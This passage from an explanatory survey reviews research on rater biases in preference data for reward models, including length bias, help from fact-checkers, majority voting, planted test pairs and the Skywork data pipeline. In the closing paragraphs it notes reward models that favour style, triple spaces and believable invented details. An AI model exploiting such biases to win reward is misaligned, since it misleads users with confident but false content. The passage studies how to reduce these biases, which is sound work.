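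The reasons raters give are a poor guide to what influenced their choice, though. A rater who sincerely writes "more informative" may still be responding to length. PRISM participants also scored how important each attribute had been in choosing their favourite answer. Chen and colleagues found that these scores closely followed how well people thought the answer did on the attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55. The scores' association with the difference in length was below 0.05, although length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings.

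People's comments about length itself were more useful. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. This bonus shrank by 0.8 points for each standard deviation increase in requests for shorter answers in the participant's other conversations. So it is probably better to ask raters "Was this answer too long?" than to hope they mention it.

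Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask raters which features mattered to their choice. They assume that a feature the rater doesn't mention didn't matter, so they add a second pair with that feature swapped between the two options and keep the label. Suppose a rater prefers a correct answer of 200 words to a wrong one of 100 words, and mentions only correctness. The method adds a pair in which the correct answer has 100 words and the wrong one has 200, with the correct answer still labeled as preferred. Across the two pairs, length no longer predicts the label.

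They tested this with 36 people who judged pairs of mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. One group only chose the better mushroom, a second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and a third did both and described the features that mattered. The descriptions led to more accurate reward models from the same number of comparisons, especially when few features mattered. The group that compared every feature without giving descriptions took longer and found the task harder than the group that only chose. The group that gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, but with 12 people per group, a real increase could easily have gone undetected.

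The participants applied a scoring rule the researchers had given them, so they knew which features mattered. Raters of chatbot answers may not know that length swayed them. The method still gives the right result if they would reject that influence, because it removes the influence of any feature they don't mention. But it would also remove the influence of a story's pacing if a reader enjoyed the pacing but couldn't describe it. Peng and colleagues add that features of a text are harder to swap than those of a mushroom.

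Rubrics have the same weakness, because they leave out what raters can't articulate. This matters much more for short stories than for code, as the articulability gap showed. A developer can reduce the loss by collecting an overall choice alongside the separate ratings and having someone read the pairs where the two disagree. Some disagreements will come from surface cues and others from a quality missing from the rubric.

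### Giving raters more help

Raters may rely on tone partly because checking the facts takes too long. Giving them more time should help, but there seems to be no controlled test of how it changes their reliance on tone or length. The argument for using expert raters is stronger. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that automatic scorers often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve these scorers. But people qualified to judge long answers are hard to hire, and as the three psychiatrists showed, they may disagree about what a good answer is.

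The best evidence that helping annotators improves their labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs, with more help on some sets than others. The researchers then measured how much each set improved a reward model's average benchmark score.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No newly checked pairs | 71.0 | |
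| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task, the qualities wanted and how to judge that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be noise, but the largest is well beyond that. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. We can't tell which tool mattered most. The scores also measure the reward model's general accuracy, not how much the annotators relied on style.

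*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine versions of an AI fact-checker that gave raters different kinds of help. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, either with one of these versions or unaided. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. The only version that significantly improved on this showed search results and selected quotations but no verdict, and raised accuracy to 73.3%.

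Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdicts with reasoning reached 84 to 86% accuracy when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and overall they showed no significant gain. Showing raters two opposing arguments neither misled nor helped them.

The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. Checking is also slow. Raters checked about 14 of the harder sentences an hour, and at that pace a 20-sentence answer would take nearly an hour and a half.

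These results show that sources can help people judge facts. Raters with better evidence would probably rely less on a confident tone, but the study didn't measure this.

Model-written critiques have had mixed results. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' output, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

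Help from models may also introduce the models' own biases. In the small comparison of formatted and plain answers in *Judging the Judges*, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Raters who see such a model's verdict may adopt its bias toward formatting. Showing raters sources without a verdict reduces this risk, though the model still chooses the sources. Raters can also record a first choice before seeing any advice. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance.

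A developer can measure how the help influences raters by withholding it from some of them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used this design for a different labelling task, comparing three ways of showing people a model's suggested labels with showing no suggestions.

### Handling the labels

Several raters per item are better than one when there is a right answer. On the full set of sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, single unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over about five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Voting cancels out errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors from a shortcut they all share.

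Majority voting can do harm on matters of taste. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred answers with a disclaimer, which gave a reward gap of 0.41. If nine raters judge each pair and the majority decides, the disclaimer wins 73% of pairs and the gap grows to 1.01. The reward model then learns a stronger preference than people have, and training exaggerates it further. Keeping every vote, or training on the share of votes, avoids this.

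Raters are also inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This reduces noise, but it doesn't remove consistent biases, such as a rater's preference for long answers.

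**Planted test pairs.** A developer can include pairs with a known answer to see what raters respond to. Attention checks work in a similar way to detect careless raters. The same memory study removed 151 of 972 judgements for failed checks, incomplete answers or odd behaviour. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) had people compare cases of possible AI bias and, 10% of the time, replaced the comparison with one of 30 fixed pairs to measure agreement.

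To test for surface cues, developers could plant pairs that set a neat, confident answer with a serious error against a plain, correct one. The share of raters who choose the wrong answer would directly measure reliance on those cues. If 10% of pairs are planted, someone who judges 100 pairs sees only about ten of them. If they get three wrong, their true error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so planted pairs are better for comparing groups of raters than for dismissing individuals. The pairs also need a correct answer that isn't a matter of taste, or the developer will be selecting raters who share its preferences.

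**Relabelling suspect pairs.** Correcting a few labels can matter a great deal, as the relabelled refusals from Chatbot Arena showed, but it is hard to find the ones that need correcting. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. They used these scores and ratings of the prompts to select pairs from all five. The resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and led to better performance on key benchmarks.

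A label can be correct even when it conflicts with a reward model's scores. If the reward model is biased toward long answers, it will flag many of the pairs in which a short answer deservedly won, and removing these would strengthen the bias. Before deleting or reversing the flagged pairs, a developer should check whether short winners are over-represented among them and have people read a sample.

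Liu and colleagues combined several of these methods to build the Skywork data. People checked a small set of pairs under the strict protocol. Language models then labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples and focusing on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. Later, reward models filtered tens of millions of further pairs, leaving 26 million.

In a test of one round, human checking improved the reward model by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone improved it by only 0.1. Giving the language models human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model.

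The finished reward models relied much less on style. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 49.3%, and its successor, built on the same language model, scored 86.5%. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised this to 93.5%. The new training set was also hundreds of times larger, so not all of the improvement comes from better labels.

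Yet Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that favours triple spaces, comes from this series. Few of the pairs can have contained triple spaces, so the annotators had little chance to correct that. It also favours believable invented details, which is more surprising because annotators had to look up factual claims. But people checked only a small fraction of the pairs, and language models and reward models handled the rest.
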